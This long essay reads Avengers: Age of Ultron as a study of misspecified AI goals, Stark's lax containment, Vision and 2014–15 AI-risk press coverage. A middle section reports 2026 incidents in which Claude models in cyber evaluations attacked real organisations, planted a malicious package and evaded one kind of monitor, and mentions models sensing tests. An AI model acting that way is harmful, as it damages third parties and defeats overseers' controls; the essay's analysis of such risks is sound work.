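The reporters also asked Robert Downey Jr. whether Ultron was Stark's dark side, or whether the two were like father and son. "Um, no, it's not really that," he said. He said instead that every impulse starts out as a positive one, and that Stark's solution becomes the problem. He was playing down the family drama that the director kept describing. As the actor playing Stark, he was naturally more interested in Stark's reasons than in Ultron's, and the misspecified goal is easiest to see in Stark's reasons.

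### How Marvel sold the film

The studio's publicity for the release was vaguer than either of them. In the official synopsis, Stark tries to "jumpstart a dormant peacekeeping program" and "things go awry". That could happen because of a bug, sabotage or a bad objective, and the synopsis is consistent with all three. Screen Rant's *How & Why Ultron's Origins & Powers Are Different* reported that some comics readers thought the "dormant" program was Pym's old software. In what looked like merchandise artwork, Ultron started out as a simple program found in the ruins of the alien invasion. If that were so, his goals might have had nothing to do with Stark.

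The later blurb on Disney+ is more definite. It opens with "Good intentions wreak havoc", says Stark creates Ultron "unwittingly", and mentions the promise of world peace through mass extinction. This makes it the studio's best statement of the wrong-goal reading, although it also calls Ultron a monster. But the blurb is a streaming service's advertisement and doesn't show what Whedon had in mind when he wrote the script.

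The first trailer, released in October 2014, uses a sinister arrangement of "I've Got No Strings", from Disney's *Pinocchio* (1940). Pinocchio sings it in a puppet show to boast that nobody controls him, and the showman then locks him in a cage. Just before the song starts, Ultron promises to show us "something beautiful", by which he means everyone screaming for mercy. The trailer presents him as a puppet that has got free and will enjoy it.

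That is almost the opposite of a misspecified goal. A machine with the wrong objective still has strings, because it pursues the objective someone gave it. Screaming wouldn't help it meet that objective, just as it wouldn't help a machine that counts wars.

An extended trailer in November added the other idea, that of a peacekeeper turning on the people it protects. In the trailer's version of Ultron's speech at the party, the one path to peace is "your extinction", Bam Smack Pow (2014) reported, while in the finished film it is the Avengers' extinction. Bam Smack Pow took "your" to mean the team too, but people who had not seen the film could easily hear it as meaning all of us. Anyone who heard it that way got the idea in a few seconds, and more clearly than in the film.

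### Does Whedon's intention settle the matter?

Whedon's interviews settle what he meant Ultron to be. They were promotional, which gave him reason to present his robot as unlike any other, and he was still rewriting during the shoot. But he described much the same character before, during and after filming, and the scenes in which Ultron loses his temper match that description.

Most people who saw the film had not read SFX, however, and knew only what was on the screen. Those who left thinking that Ultron had father issues still understood the film as Whedon hoped, because of what he chose to dwell on. He thought of Ultron as a wounded son and wrote scenes to show that, including one in which Ultron cuts off a man's arm over a comparison with Stark. The phrase about peace that Ultron finds in Stark's recordings goes by in seconds.

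A plot can have implications that its writer wasn't thinking about. Whedon could have simply used the comics' Ultron, an angry child who already had a plan to destroy humanity. He added a peacekeeping program, apparently for Stark's sake, so his Ultron starts with an incomplete instruction. A machine following that instruction could conclude that peace requires human extinction, without being angry. Viewers who notice this are responding to something in the film, even if Whedon never gave it much thought. It would be odd to reject their reading because he didn't intend it, since a misspecified goal is itself an instruction that differs from what someone meant.

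The film gives the catastrophe two causes, Ultron's peacekeeping goal and his resentment, and either would be enough. The story would be roughly the 1968 comic without the peacekeeping and roughly the 2021 animated episode without the resentment. Nothing in the film forces viewers to choose between the two causes, and the anger is much easier to see. Viewers who already think that dangerous machines are angry machines have no reason to look for another explanation.

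## What did Stark and Banner do wrong in building him?

The way Stark and Banner ran the project gave Ultron the chance to kill, whether he does it for peace or out of resentment. Some of their mistakes would have been dangerous even if they had given him the right goal.

### Three days in the lab

The project begins with the nightmare Wanda gives Stark in Sokovia, in which Rogers tells him he could have saved the team. She then lets him take the scepter. According to the Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki, she hopes his fear will drive him to build something that destroys him. So Stark sets out to design a defence for the whole planet while badly frightened by a vision an enemy gave him.

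Thor plans to take the scepter to Asgard, his home world, but first lets Stark and Banner study it for a few days, until a party to celebrate the raid. Stark soon shows Banner the intelligence inside the scepter's gem. A novelisation of the film on the e-book site Zhangyue, which follows the scene closely, describes two holograms. One is J.A.R.V.I.S., an orange pattern of straight lines that Stark designed himself. The other is the gem's intelligence, which is blue and has hundreds of connected points for every one in J.A.R.V.I.S. Banner says it seems to be thinking, though not like a human mind.

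Stark wants to use it for Ultron. Banner had thought Ultron was a fantasy, and he calls the new plan a "man-size if". Stark then appeals to Banner's worry about turning into the Hulk, a giant he cannot control. The two men have built a system called Veronica to restrain the Hulk, but Stark asks Banner to imagine a life without that worry. When Banner says he helped design Veronica, Stark replies that it was a "worst-case measure" and asks him about a best case.

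Stark and Banner have three days, because the data is too dense for J.A.R.V.I.S. to download and they can only work while the scepter is in the building. Banner realises that Stark doesn't intend to tell the team. Stark says there is no time for a "city hall debate", and that he doesn't want to hear the "man was not meant to meddle" medley, a line Shmoop quotes in its study guide. Banner raises his doubts and never says yes, but he loses the argument and gets to work.

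Every trial fails, and J.A.R.V.I.S. offers to keep running variations during the party. In the novelisation, the word "fail" is still blinking on the display as Stark leaves, and another screen soon shows a successful interface. J.A.R.V.I.S. tells Ultron that he isn't certain what triggered him, then says that Ultron is malfunctioning and politely suggests that Ultron shut down for a moment. This request is the only emergency procedure we see. J.A.R.V.I.S. can't get into the mainframe, and everyone who might have helped is at the party.

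### Which mistakes mattered most?

Using the gem made all the other mistakes worse. Stark had some reason to be confident, since he had built AI before. A fan defence of him on TV Tropes lists J.A.R.V.I.S., a later assistant named F.R.I.D.A.Y., and Karen, who runs Spider-Man's suit. Karen comes from a film made two years later, but J.A.R.V.I.S. is a fair example. He began as a computer interface and gradually took on more work until he ran much of Stark's business. Stark had written him and watched him for years.

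Stark had neither advantage with the gem, which came out of an enemy's weapon. After days of failed trials, he was still asking what he and Banner had missed. Even a perfectly worded goal might not have helped, because nobody knew how to give this system a goal or how to check that it had adopted one.

Stark also set no limits on what Ultron could do. A list of forbidden acts might not have helped much, since the machine that counts wars could obey a ban on killing and still end the human race. Limiting his access would have been more useful. Ultron wakes up with access to the Avengers' files, the internet, the Iron Legion, and a workshop where mechanical arms can build him a body from spare parts. The trials didn't require robots, although a planetary guard would need them eventually. In the novelisation, Banner later finds that all their work has gone and says Ultron used the internet as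 "an escape hatch".

There was also no reliable way to stop Ultron. Rogers calls J.A.R.V.I.S. "our first line of defense", but Ultron could reach J.A.R.V.I.S., and there was no other defense. Stark and Banner knew the need for a separate safeguard, because they had already built Veronica to restrain the Hulk if Banner lost control.

Ultron's access and the lack of an off switch would have mattered even if his goal had been right. If he had wanted exactly what Stark wanted, to protect people from invaders, he could still have mistaken a friendly visitor for an invader, such as Thor, who regularly arrives from another world. Somebody would have needed to call the robots off quickly. Ultron might even have resisted in order to protect people, if he was sure that calling off the robots was a mistake.

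The secrecy would have been wrong in any case, because Stark was putting everyone on Earth under an armed guard without asking them. It also deprived him of useful advice. The teammates he didn't tell could have asked who would watch the machine during the party, even though none of them was an expert on AI, as TV Tropes points out in his defence. Thor would also have had a say, since he had agreed to a study of the scepter, not to its use in a weapons system. The deadline was partly Stark's own doing, because it was the date of a party he was hosting and he could have asked Thor for another month.

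Stark and Banner's most avoidable mistake was leaving the trials running with no human present. "We weren't even close to an interface," Stark protests afterwards. He means this as a defence, but it also explains the accident, because after three days of failure the system seemed harmless and neither man thought it needed guarding.

### A test with an open door

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed a series of accidents that began with a similar false assumption. It tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the information, and they said that the models had no internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, the connection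 was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, could have exposed the problem sooner.

Some of the models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and broke into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. Fifteen systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. Anthropic discovered this months after the earliest attacks, when it searched 141,006 old test runs. The victims it could contact had not noticed the attacks.

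At first, Anthropic thought this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they met was part of a simulation. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

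Stark and Anthropic each believed that a system was contained or inactive, and neither was watching when that turned out to be false. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had really been isolated, whatever was wrong with the models. Similarly, Ultron could have done little more than talk if he had been built on a computer with no connections.

Using one AI to watch another can also fail in both cases. In the film, Ultron overpowers J.A.R.V.I.S. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 attack, one kind missed the attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Another kind, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

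But the Claude models kept to the task they had been given. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. One stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. Ultron deceives his allies and announces that he has gone beyond his mission. The incidents are closer to goal misspecification than much of his behaviour is, because the models pursued an incomplete instruction too hard, with no sign of malice.

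They also show that bringing in outsiders would not necessarily have saved Stark. Anthropic was running safety tests with a specialist partner, and the misunderstanding arose in that partnership.

### Was Stark right about the threat?

Stark had better reasons to be afraid than the nightmare. During the invasion of New York, he carried a nuclear missile through a portal in the sky and saw the army on the other side. In the argument after the party, he tells the team that nothing they do on Earth will matter if that army comes back, and asks how they were planning to beat it. Rogers says, "Together." When Stark says they will lose, Rogers replies, "Then we'll do that together, too," which doesn't answer Stark's question.

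The later films show that Stark was right about the danger. In *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), Thanos wipes out half of all life in the universe. At the start of Christopher Markus and Stephen McFeely's screenplay for *Avengers: Endgame* (2019), a starving Stark reminds Rogers that he had wanted a suit of armour around the world, "whether it impacted our precious freedoms or not". Rogers says that it didn't work out. According to CinemaBlend's *The Russo Brothers Don't Think Iron Man Was Wrong About Ultron*, the film's directors, Anthony and Joe Russo, defended Stark's reasoning, though Joe Russo also thought Rogers had valid points.

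CinemaBlend adds that Earth would have benefited from Stark's defence when Thanos arrived. That is much less certain, because the films show that the threat was real but not that Stark's robots could have stopped it. Ultron does beat Thanos in the animated episode, but only after devastating Earth himself. In *Endgame*, the surviving heroes win by working together, which is roughly what Rogers had proposed.

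Rogers makes his own case at a farmhouse where the team is hiding. Stark says they fight so they can end the fight and go home. Rogers answers, in Shmoop's transcription, "Every time someone tries to win a war before it starts, innocent people die." He recently saw one such attempt in *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), in which the security agency S.H.I.E.L.D. builds airborne gunships to kill people an algorithm has identified as future threats. After Ultron's attack, Rogers complains that the Avengers were supposed to be different from S.H.I.E.L.D.

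The Daily Beast linked the Marvel films, "and Ultron in particular", to debates about the War on Terror. It quoted Joe Russo, who co-directed *The Winter Soldier*, asking whether we should pre-emptively kill 100 people if it would make us safer, and whether we should still do it if the number were 1,000, or a million. Russo was talking about his own film, but Ultron takes the same logic to its extreme.

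The Hooded Utilitarian's *Punching Your Problems Away* notes that the film's last big action sequence ends with the heroes shooting down drones, as in *Iron Man 3* and *The Winter Soldier*. It also finds it odd that *The Winter Soldier* was praised for opposing the surveillance state while few people wrote about the politics of *Ultron*. The Mary Sue's *How Captain America*, an article mainly about a later film, complains that the Avengers have not always programmed their robots well enough to tell civilians from combatants. Raffaele Alberto Ventura (2015) writes in *Philosophy Now* that the film recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about America's defence industry, which Ventura describes as beyond democratic control.

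Shmoop objects that even a flawless Ultron would have meant arresting people for things they might be about to do. If so, the fault lies in what Stark wanted as well as in how Ultron understood it, and stating that goal more carefully would only have made Ultron better at carrying it out.

Rogers's argument may be unfair to Stark, who spoke of keeping out aliens. Stopping invaders when they arrive is not starting a war, so the argument applies only if Ultron was also going to police people. But Stark never answered Banner's point that, with aliens kept out, people would be the only threat left. He also never said what Ultron should do about them, which is the part of the goal Rogers would have asked about.

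### The Sokovia Accords

Governments respond in *Captain America: Civil War* (2016). The film opens with an Avengers operation in Lagos that kills bystanders. Michael Wood wrote in the London Review of Books that the damage in this film is "not just scenic and generic, it is collateral". After Lagos, the American secretary of state presents the team with the Sokovia Accords, an agreement approved by 117 countries. Under the accords, the Avengers would no longer be a private organisation and would act only when a United Nations panel decided they should.

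Stark, who has just met the mother of a young man who died in Sokovia, signs the treaty, and Rogers refuses. Rogers is fairly consistent in not wanting to hand over his judgement to a machine or a committee, though he and Stark seem to have changed places, since Stark once angered him by not consulting his own friends. Stark still wants something that will guarantee safety, and he tries a treaty after failing with a machine.

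The treaty deals with the wrong part of the disaster. It is named after the country Ultron attacked, but as the film describes it, the treaty controls when the Avengers may fight. It doesn't require anyone to submit an AI for review or test it away from the internet. The plot soon moves even further from AI safety. *Captain America*, on Shamus Young's blog, recounts that the new authorities first want to kill the Winter Soldier, a brainwashed assassin who was Rogers's childhood friend.

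The security expert Bruce Schneier and three co-authors studied three superhero stories, including *Civil War*, for what they teach about security. According to the abstract quoted in *Superhero Movies and Security Lessons* (Schneier, 2019), they argued that such stories let audiences enjoy enormous power while recognising that it needs ethical or legal limits. That argument suits *Civil War*, where the heroes use their power in public, but Stark built Ultron in his own laboratory, between missions. If the Accords had already been in force, he could have obeyed them and still built Ultron, then taken the same risk again with Vision.

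## Does Vision show a better way to build an AI?

Vision turns out well, but Stark and Banner build him much as they built Ultron, using the same gem in the same tower, and again without the team's agreement. If Vision shows a better way to build an AI, it must lie in what they changed, and they changed less than we might expect from his good behaviour.

### The second attempt

Ultron forces Helen Cho to make Vision's body in Seoul, intending it for himself. He is copying himself into it when Wanda frees Cho from the scepter's control, and Cho stops the transfer. The Avengers bring the body, still sealed in the machine that made it, to New York, and Banner assumes they are going to destroy it.

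Stark has found J.A.R.V.I.S. online and asks Banner to help load him into the body. Banner says he is caught in a loop, and that this is exactly where everything went wrong. Stark answers that everyone already thinks they are mad scientists, so they should own it. Banner gives in, as he did before. Rogers arrives with the twins and tells Stark to shut the machine down, Stark refuses, and Pietro pulls out the cables. During the fight that follows, Thor jumps onto the machine and completes the process with lightning.

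Thor learned from a vision at a magical pool that the gem is an Infinity Stone, and he now believes the team cannot beat Ultron without it. SlashFilm treats Thor's use of his hammer to create something as a turning point for him, because he is usually a destroyer.

The decision-making behind Vision is worse than it was for Ultron. Stark kept the Ultron program secret, so his teammates could not object. This time they object and he carries on anyway, and Thor then settles the argument without consulting anyone. The safety measures are no better. Nobody tests the new mind before it wakes, nobody has an off switch, and the body is far stronger than the half-built robot Ultron started with.

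Stark does have a better excuse this time, because Ultron is already loose and doing nothing now carries a risk it didn't before. He also has something better to build with in J.A.R.V.I.S., who has spent much of the film keeping Ultron away from the nuclear launch codes. According to Stark, J.A.R.V.I.S. did this after dumping his own memory, without knowing who he was. So J.A.R.V.I.S. kept protecting people when he had no orders and nobody was watching him, and Stark never had evidence like that about the gem.

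But that evidence is about J.A.R.V.I.S., and Stark is doing more than giving J.A.R.V.I.S. a body. When Banner asks how Stark knows that J.A.R.V.I.S. will prevail over Ultron inside it, Stark can only reply that J.A.R.V.I.S. has been winning so far. The android says he is neither Ultron nor J.A.R.V.I.S., and Stark admits that they have made something new.

### What Vision says

Rogers asks Vision whether he is on their side. Vision says he doesn't think it's that simple. Barton, the team's archer, tells him it had better get simple soon, and Vision replies, "I am on the side of life. Ultron isn't." He explains that Ultron will end it all.

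"The side of life" is no more precise a goal than "peace in our time". It doesn't specify whose life, or what to do when one life threatens another. Ultron could have used the phrase himself in Seoul, where he talked about extinctions as if they were good for the planet. Vision is safer because he assumes, without being told, that being on the side of life includes being on the side of the people who are alive now.

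This suggests a different remedy from rewriting the objective, which is what the designer in the worked example about wars kept doing. The wording of Vision's objective hardly matters because he already cares about what it leaves out. Designers would like a system like that, but the scene doesn't show how to build one.

Vision also says he doesn't want to kill Ultron, who is unique and in pain, but that the pain will "roll over the earth". He sees Ultron's pain as the source of the danger, as Whedon does, and never suggests that Ultron misunderstood an instruction.

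Vision then admits, in Shmoop's transcription, "Maybe I am a monster. I don't think I'd know if I were one." He adds that there may be no way to make the others trust him. Shmoop applies the lines to any popular technology that takes on a life of its own, but they apply more exactly to misspecified goals. A system that has the wrong goal, and judges itself by that goal, will honestly report that it is doing well, as Ultron does throughout the film. Vision understands that his own word is poor evidence, although a clever liar might say the same thing to seem modest.

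Whedon wanted viewers to find Vision gentle and still wonder whether he might murder them. Before the film came out, he told SFX that Vision is free of the team's pain and self-doubt and "very certain", but that "we're not certain what he's certain of", as JoBlo's *Joss Whedon talks The Vision and Ultron from Avengers* reported. The finished speech is a little different, because Vision doubts himself and is certain only about what he and the team must do next.

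At the end, Vision talks alone with Ultron, who has one damaged body left. Ultron says that Stark "asked for a savior, and settled for a slave". Vision suggests they are both disappointments, and Ultron laughs and agrees. Vision says people are odd because they treat order and chaos as opposites and try to control what they can't, but that there is grace in their failings. When Ultron protests that people are doomed, Vision agrees but says that "a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts".

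Ultron and Vision both expect humanity to end. Ultron takes that as a reason to get rid of it, while Vision calls it a privilege to be among people. Since they agree on the facts, more information would not have changed Ultron's mind. When Ultron calls him unbearably naive, Vision replies that he was born yesterday, which is almost literally true, and destroys him. But Vision's attitude toward humanity is less comforting than it sounds, since a guardian who finds beauty in things that don't last might not try very hard to preserve them.

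### Raising an AI

In *Building Ultron*, the neuroscientist Dwayne Godwin (2015) attributes Vision's good character to J.A.R.V.I.S. Godwin considers the usual ways to contain a dangerous AI, such as isolating it from networks, slowing it down or keeping it out of factories. He calls these partial solutions and doubts that any container would hold a superintelligence. He sees another approach in J.A.R.V.I.S., who learned his ethics over many years as Stark's companion, more like the way a human brain learns. Part of the solution, Godwin suggests, may be to "raise your children well", which is more mundane than Asimov's laws of robotics or another failsafe algorithm. He writes that AIs we raised might outgrow us and leave, but they would be less likely to hate us.

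The idea fits the difference between the two characters. Ultron learned about people in minutes, from records of their wars, with nobody to correct him. J.A.R.V.I.S. spent years answering questions, running a house and trying to talk Stark out of things. The animated episode in which Ultron wins is almost a controlled comparison, because he gets Vision's body and gem without J.A.R.V.I.S., and he kills nearly everyone.

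The 2021 Disney+ series *WandaVision* offers a similar comparison. After Thanos kills Vision, a government agency rebuilds him without the gem, blocks his memories and orders him to destroy a copy of Vision that Wanda has created. He attacks, but the copy persuades him that it is unclear which of them is the true Vision. The copy then unblocks his memories, and he gives up the fight. His past seems to matter more than his body or his orders, as Godwin would expect.

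Still, the films show little of J.A.R.V.I.S.'s upbringing and never show anyone teaching him right from wrong. His main example is Stark, who is brave and generous but also secretive and reckless. J.A.R.V.I.S. helped with the secret trials that produced Ultron and told none of the other Avengers, which suggests that Stark raised him mainly to be loyal to Stark.

Stark's explanation in the lab is also a problem for Godwin. Stark says that J.A.R.V.I.S. dumped his memory but kept his protocols, which suggests that he kept the rules and lost the experience. Godwin could still be right, since people with amnesia often keep their habits and skills, and J.A.R.V.I.S. could likewise have kept what he learned without remembering the experience. The deeper problem is that raising a child works partly because children are born inclined to seek affection and copy the people around them. An AI might not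 have these inclinations, and then the same years of good company might teach it only how to behave when people are watching.

OpenAI's current guidance for its models would leave less to character. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Godwin could accept the first requirement, but the second would rule out much of what Vision does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning in the new text against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and reports that models must support attempts to correct them or shut them down. He describes the document as a set of rules for action, whereas the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude emphasises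 character and virtue. He also thinks OpenAI is wrong to play down its earlier advice to love humanity. A few months before the update, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Vision pursues that kind of goal when he takes the side of life on his own authority, and the Avengers can only hope that he means by it what they would.

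### Curing technology with technology

Whatever J.A.R.V.I.S. contributed, the heroes still respond to a disastrous AI by building another. Ventura's essay centres on this response. Thor swinging his hammer at Ultron reminds him of Ned Ludd, the legendary breaker of mechanical looms. But he denies that the film is against technology, because the Avengers win by accelerating the progress that caused the trouble, not just by smashing machines.

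Ventura takes his argument from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who held that industrial society must keep inventing technology to solve the problems its earlier technology created, because each solution has side effects of its own. Ventura hears the same idea in Banner's complaint about a loop. He also draws on Ivan Illich, another critic of industrial society, to argue that this cycle makes us dependent, because by the time we need the next invention we can no longer manage without it. Stark's career follows the pattern, since, as Ventura points out, the *Iron Man* films already had him fighting villains armed with his own company's technology.

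The later films support this. Thor leaves the gem with Vision because he thinks it will be safe there, but in *Avengers: Infinity War*, Thanos needs it to wipe out half of all life. Vision asks his friends to destroy it, even though that would probably kill him. They find this much harder to do because the gem is now part of someone they love, and they delay while they look for a way to remove it and save him. The delay gives Thanos time to reach Vision.

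Yet Vision didn't create that danger. Thanos wanted the gem and would have come for the scepter if the Avengers had left it there. Vision was also the only one in Sokovia who could shut Ultron out of the internet, which kept him from escaping as he had before. Refusing to build Vision might have been more prudent in general, but it might have been fatal that week. Ventura doesn't recommend refusal either. He recalls the comic-book story in which heroes kill Ultron's inventor and end up in a world ruled by magic, and he takes its moral to be that the alternative to progress is worse. His essay therefore does better at explaining why Stark tries again than at identifying what else he could do.

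### Was Vision a lucky second throw?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that Stark used the same method twice and was luckier the second time. Suppose the method produces a good AI with probability *p*. The chance of one failure followed by one success is then (1 − *p*) × *p*. If the method works 90% of the time, that chance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If it works only 10% of the time, the chance is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 9%. On this view, Ultron and Vision together give no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

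If using J.A.R.V.I.S. made the way Vision was built a new method, Ultron's failure no longer counts against that method, and it has succeeded in its only attempt. That result is nine times as likely from a method that works 90% of the time as from one that works 10% of the time, so it is real evidence, though from a single case. Even the better method would produce another Ultron one time in ten, and few people would accept that risk to the human race unless they already faced something worse, as the Avengers probably did.

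So the sceptic's case depends on how much difference J.A.R.V.I.S. made. The animated episode suggests he made some, but the gem had already surprised Stark once, and Stark understood it no better the second time. It's reasonable to call Vision a good bet in an emergency, but it goes too far to call him a method for building AI.

Whedon decided how Stark's gamble would turn out, and a writer who needs a hero can always make the machine one. Many fans knew the result in advance because Vision had been a hero in the comics since 1968, when Ultron built him to attack the Avengers and he turned against his maker.

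### The hammer test

The Avengers don't work through any of this, because Vision picks up Thor's hammer. Thor's father enchanted it so that only someone worthy could lift it. At the party before Ultron first appears, several of the team try and fail, though Rogers shifts it slightly, and Romanoff declines to try. PopMatters, which reads the film as a story about language, takes the hammer as a symbol of authority over words. In the plot, lifting it serves as proof of good character. After saying there may be no way to make the team trust him, Vision tells them they need to go and casually hands Thor the hammer. Nobody argues, and Rogers gives everyone three minutes to get ready.

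The hammer scene is very funny, and it is almost everything a developer could want in a test. Vision isn't trying to pass, and nobody has told him he is being tested. The hammer responds to his character, whereas tests of real models can record only behaviour. As METR found with o3, a model may suspect that a test scenario isn't real, and its good behaviour then reveals less about what it would do elsewhere. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of bad intentions, but they have no instrument that tests its character as directly as the hammer tests Vision's.

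Vision's lifting Thor's hammer suggests that he can be trusted, but it happens too late to justify building him. By then he is awake, can fly, and has already thrown himself at Thor. A developer needs to know whether a system can be trusted before switching it on. If Vision had failed to lift the hammer, the Avengers would have learned that they had a second enemy only after bringing him to life.

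A worthy AI can still be unreliable. In *Captain America: Civil War*, Vision fires at one of Rogers's allies, misses, and hits Stark's friend James Rhodes, who falls out of the sky and is partly paralysed. Nothing is wrong with Vision's values in that scene, but he explains that he became distracted, which he hadn't thought possible. Lifting Thor's hammer once also doesn't guarantee that Vision will stay worthy. Thor himself lost the use of it in his first film after his arrogance nearly started a war.

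Whedon seems to have known that the test was shaky, because he jokes about it at the end of the film. Rogers and Stark, who couldn't lift the hammer, tell Thor that Vision doesn't count because he is artificial. They point out that an elevator could lift the hammer too, and that wouldn't make the elevator worthy. They are teasing, but they raise a serious question for anyone who gives a machine a test designed for people. Thor still says that Vision can keep the gem if he can wield the hammer.

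### What *VisionQuest* changes

Disney+ brought Vision and Ultron back in *VisionQuest*, which began on 14 October 2026. Its Vision is the android from *WandaVision*, who is trying to make sense of his recovered memories, and Ultron has survived inside his mind. James Spader, who returned as Ultron, said before the release that the character had been in prison with access to the internet, television and history, and had taken up painting, according to Popverse's *After Avengers 2, Marvel's genocidal rebot Ultron became a painter*.

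*VisionQuest Ending Explained* (Cainan, 2026) describes how, in the finale, a man named Virgil Horton, also played by Spader, plans to take over Vision's body and use tiny robots to impose "tranquility and obedience" on everyone. That is close to what Ultron might have wanted if he had taken his peacekeeping job literally. But Ultron kills Horton after a bullet strikes Jocasta, the artificial woman he loves, and his new quarrel with humanity has nothing to do with keeping the peace.

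Critics in The A.V. Club's *Anatomy Of A Finale* (2026) disagreed over whether the change of motive was an improvement. William Hughes thought the 2015 film had developed Ultron too little for him to exist as a person, but he liked that the finale's climax grew out of the grief Ultron shares with Vision. Saloni Gajjar was disappointed to see another villain out to destroy humanity and another near-sacrifice by Vision. Danette Chavez felt that *WandaVision* had already told the story of a superpowered being in mourning. Jarrod Jones liked the series less than the film, and he ranked the film's last scene between the two androids among the best things Marvel has made.

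Vision handles Ultron much as he did in that scene, by talking to him about his pain. He draws Ultron into an imaginary, sitcom-style world. They have to power it together, and it begins to destroy them both. Ultron then deletes himself from Vision's memory, apparently to spare them. This looks like a sacrifice, but a scene in the credits reveals that he has survived in some of Horton's robots, with a copy of Jocasta's source code. Cainan thinks Ultron may have given up on controlling humanity and may try to bring Jocasta back.

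Ultron stops because someone understands his grief, which a machine trying only to reduce the number of wars would not do. The series therefore moves him further from a misspecified goal than the film did. It also complicates Godwin's hope. Ultron has had years to mature and has learned to love somebody, which is roughly what a good upbringing is meant to achieve, but that love gives him a new reason to want revenge when he thinks a human has killed her.

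## How did the press of 2014 and 2015 link Ultron to Musk and Hawking?

Journalists who connected Ultron with real AI in 2014 and 2015 rarely discussed Vision or Stark's mistakes in the lab. They focused on the coincidence that the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were warning the public about AI just as Marvel was selling a film about a murderous one. The articles were lively but usually poor explanations, because Hawking wanted machines to have the right goals and most of the articles used Ultron to illustrate a revolt.

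### A year of warnings

Hawking's first big warning also opened with a film, the Johnny Depp thriller *Transcendence*. In May 2014, while it was in cinemas, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) wrote in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They said that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They added that any sudden leap in machine intelligence might look different from the one in the movie.

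That August, Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Fiscal Times (2015) traced his concerns to Bostrom's work. In *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, Geier (2014) reported on 9 October that Musk had imagined a program that is told to get rid of spam email and decides the best way is to get rid of people. The example, in which the program has no malice but its goal is misspecified, could have come from Bostrom's book.

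Marvel released the first *Age of Ultron* trailer on Wednesday 22 October 2014. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reports that Musk spoke at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium that Friday. When somebody in the audience asked about AI, he guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulation. He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." In the stories, he said, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, printed his answer in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*.

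On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI. He feared that an AI able to match humans would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow evolution, could not compete.

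The open letter of January 2015 was much calmer. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, drafted it. Hawking and Musk signed alongside researchers from leading universities and from companies such as Google and Microsoft, according to *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). The letter called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

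On 15 January Musk committed $10 million to that research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the institute's announcement, which Robohub reprinted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). On Twitter he joked that it's all fun and games "until someone loses an I". The car site Jalopnik reported the news under the headline *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015).

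Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also expressed concern on 28 January, answering a question on Reddit. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) took its headline from his last remark, that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

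*Age of Ultron* opened in British cinemas in April and in the United States on 1 May. Less than two weeks later, Hawking spoke about AI at Zeitgeist, a Google conference near London.

### October 2014

Business Insider linked the film to Hawking's and Musk's warnings within days of the trailer. In *The Next 'Avengers' Movie Might Demonize Artificial Intelligence All Over Again* (2014), Dave Smith began with the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that Hollywood makes technology look frightening, and called *Age of Ultron* the next example. He then wrote that Hawking and Musk had warned about AI systems "somehow programmed to be malicious".

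Neither warning was about ill will. The spam filter in Musk's example has none, and the passage Smith quoted next from Hawking's article is about whether anyone will be able to control AI in the long run. Near the end of the piece, though, Smith asked what would happen if humans became an "obstacle" between a robot and its objective, which comes close to the problem of misspecified goals. Smith attributed the danger to robots choosing their own objectives, but people can just as easily be in the way of an objective that other people chose.

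The following week, Dan Van Winkle wrote up the MIT talk for The Mary Sue as *Elon Musk Is Afraid We Might Create Ultron* (2014). He joked that whoever had thought of this viral marketing for the film deserved a raise. In the exchange he transcribed, Musk doesn't mention Ultron. The interviewer brought up HAL, the only fictional machine mentioned, and Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" next to the AI he had in mind.

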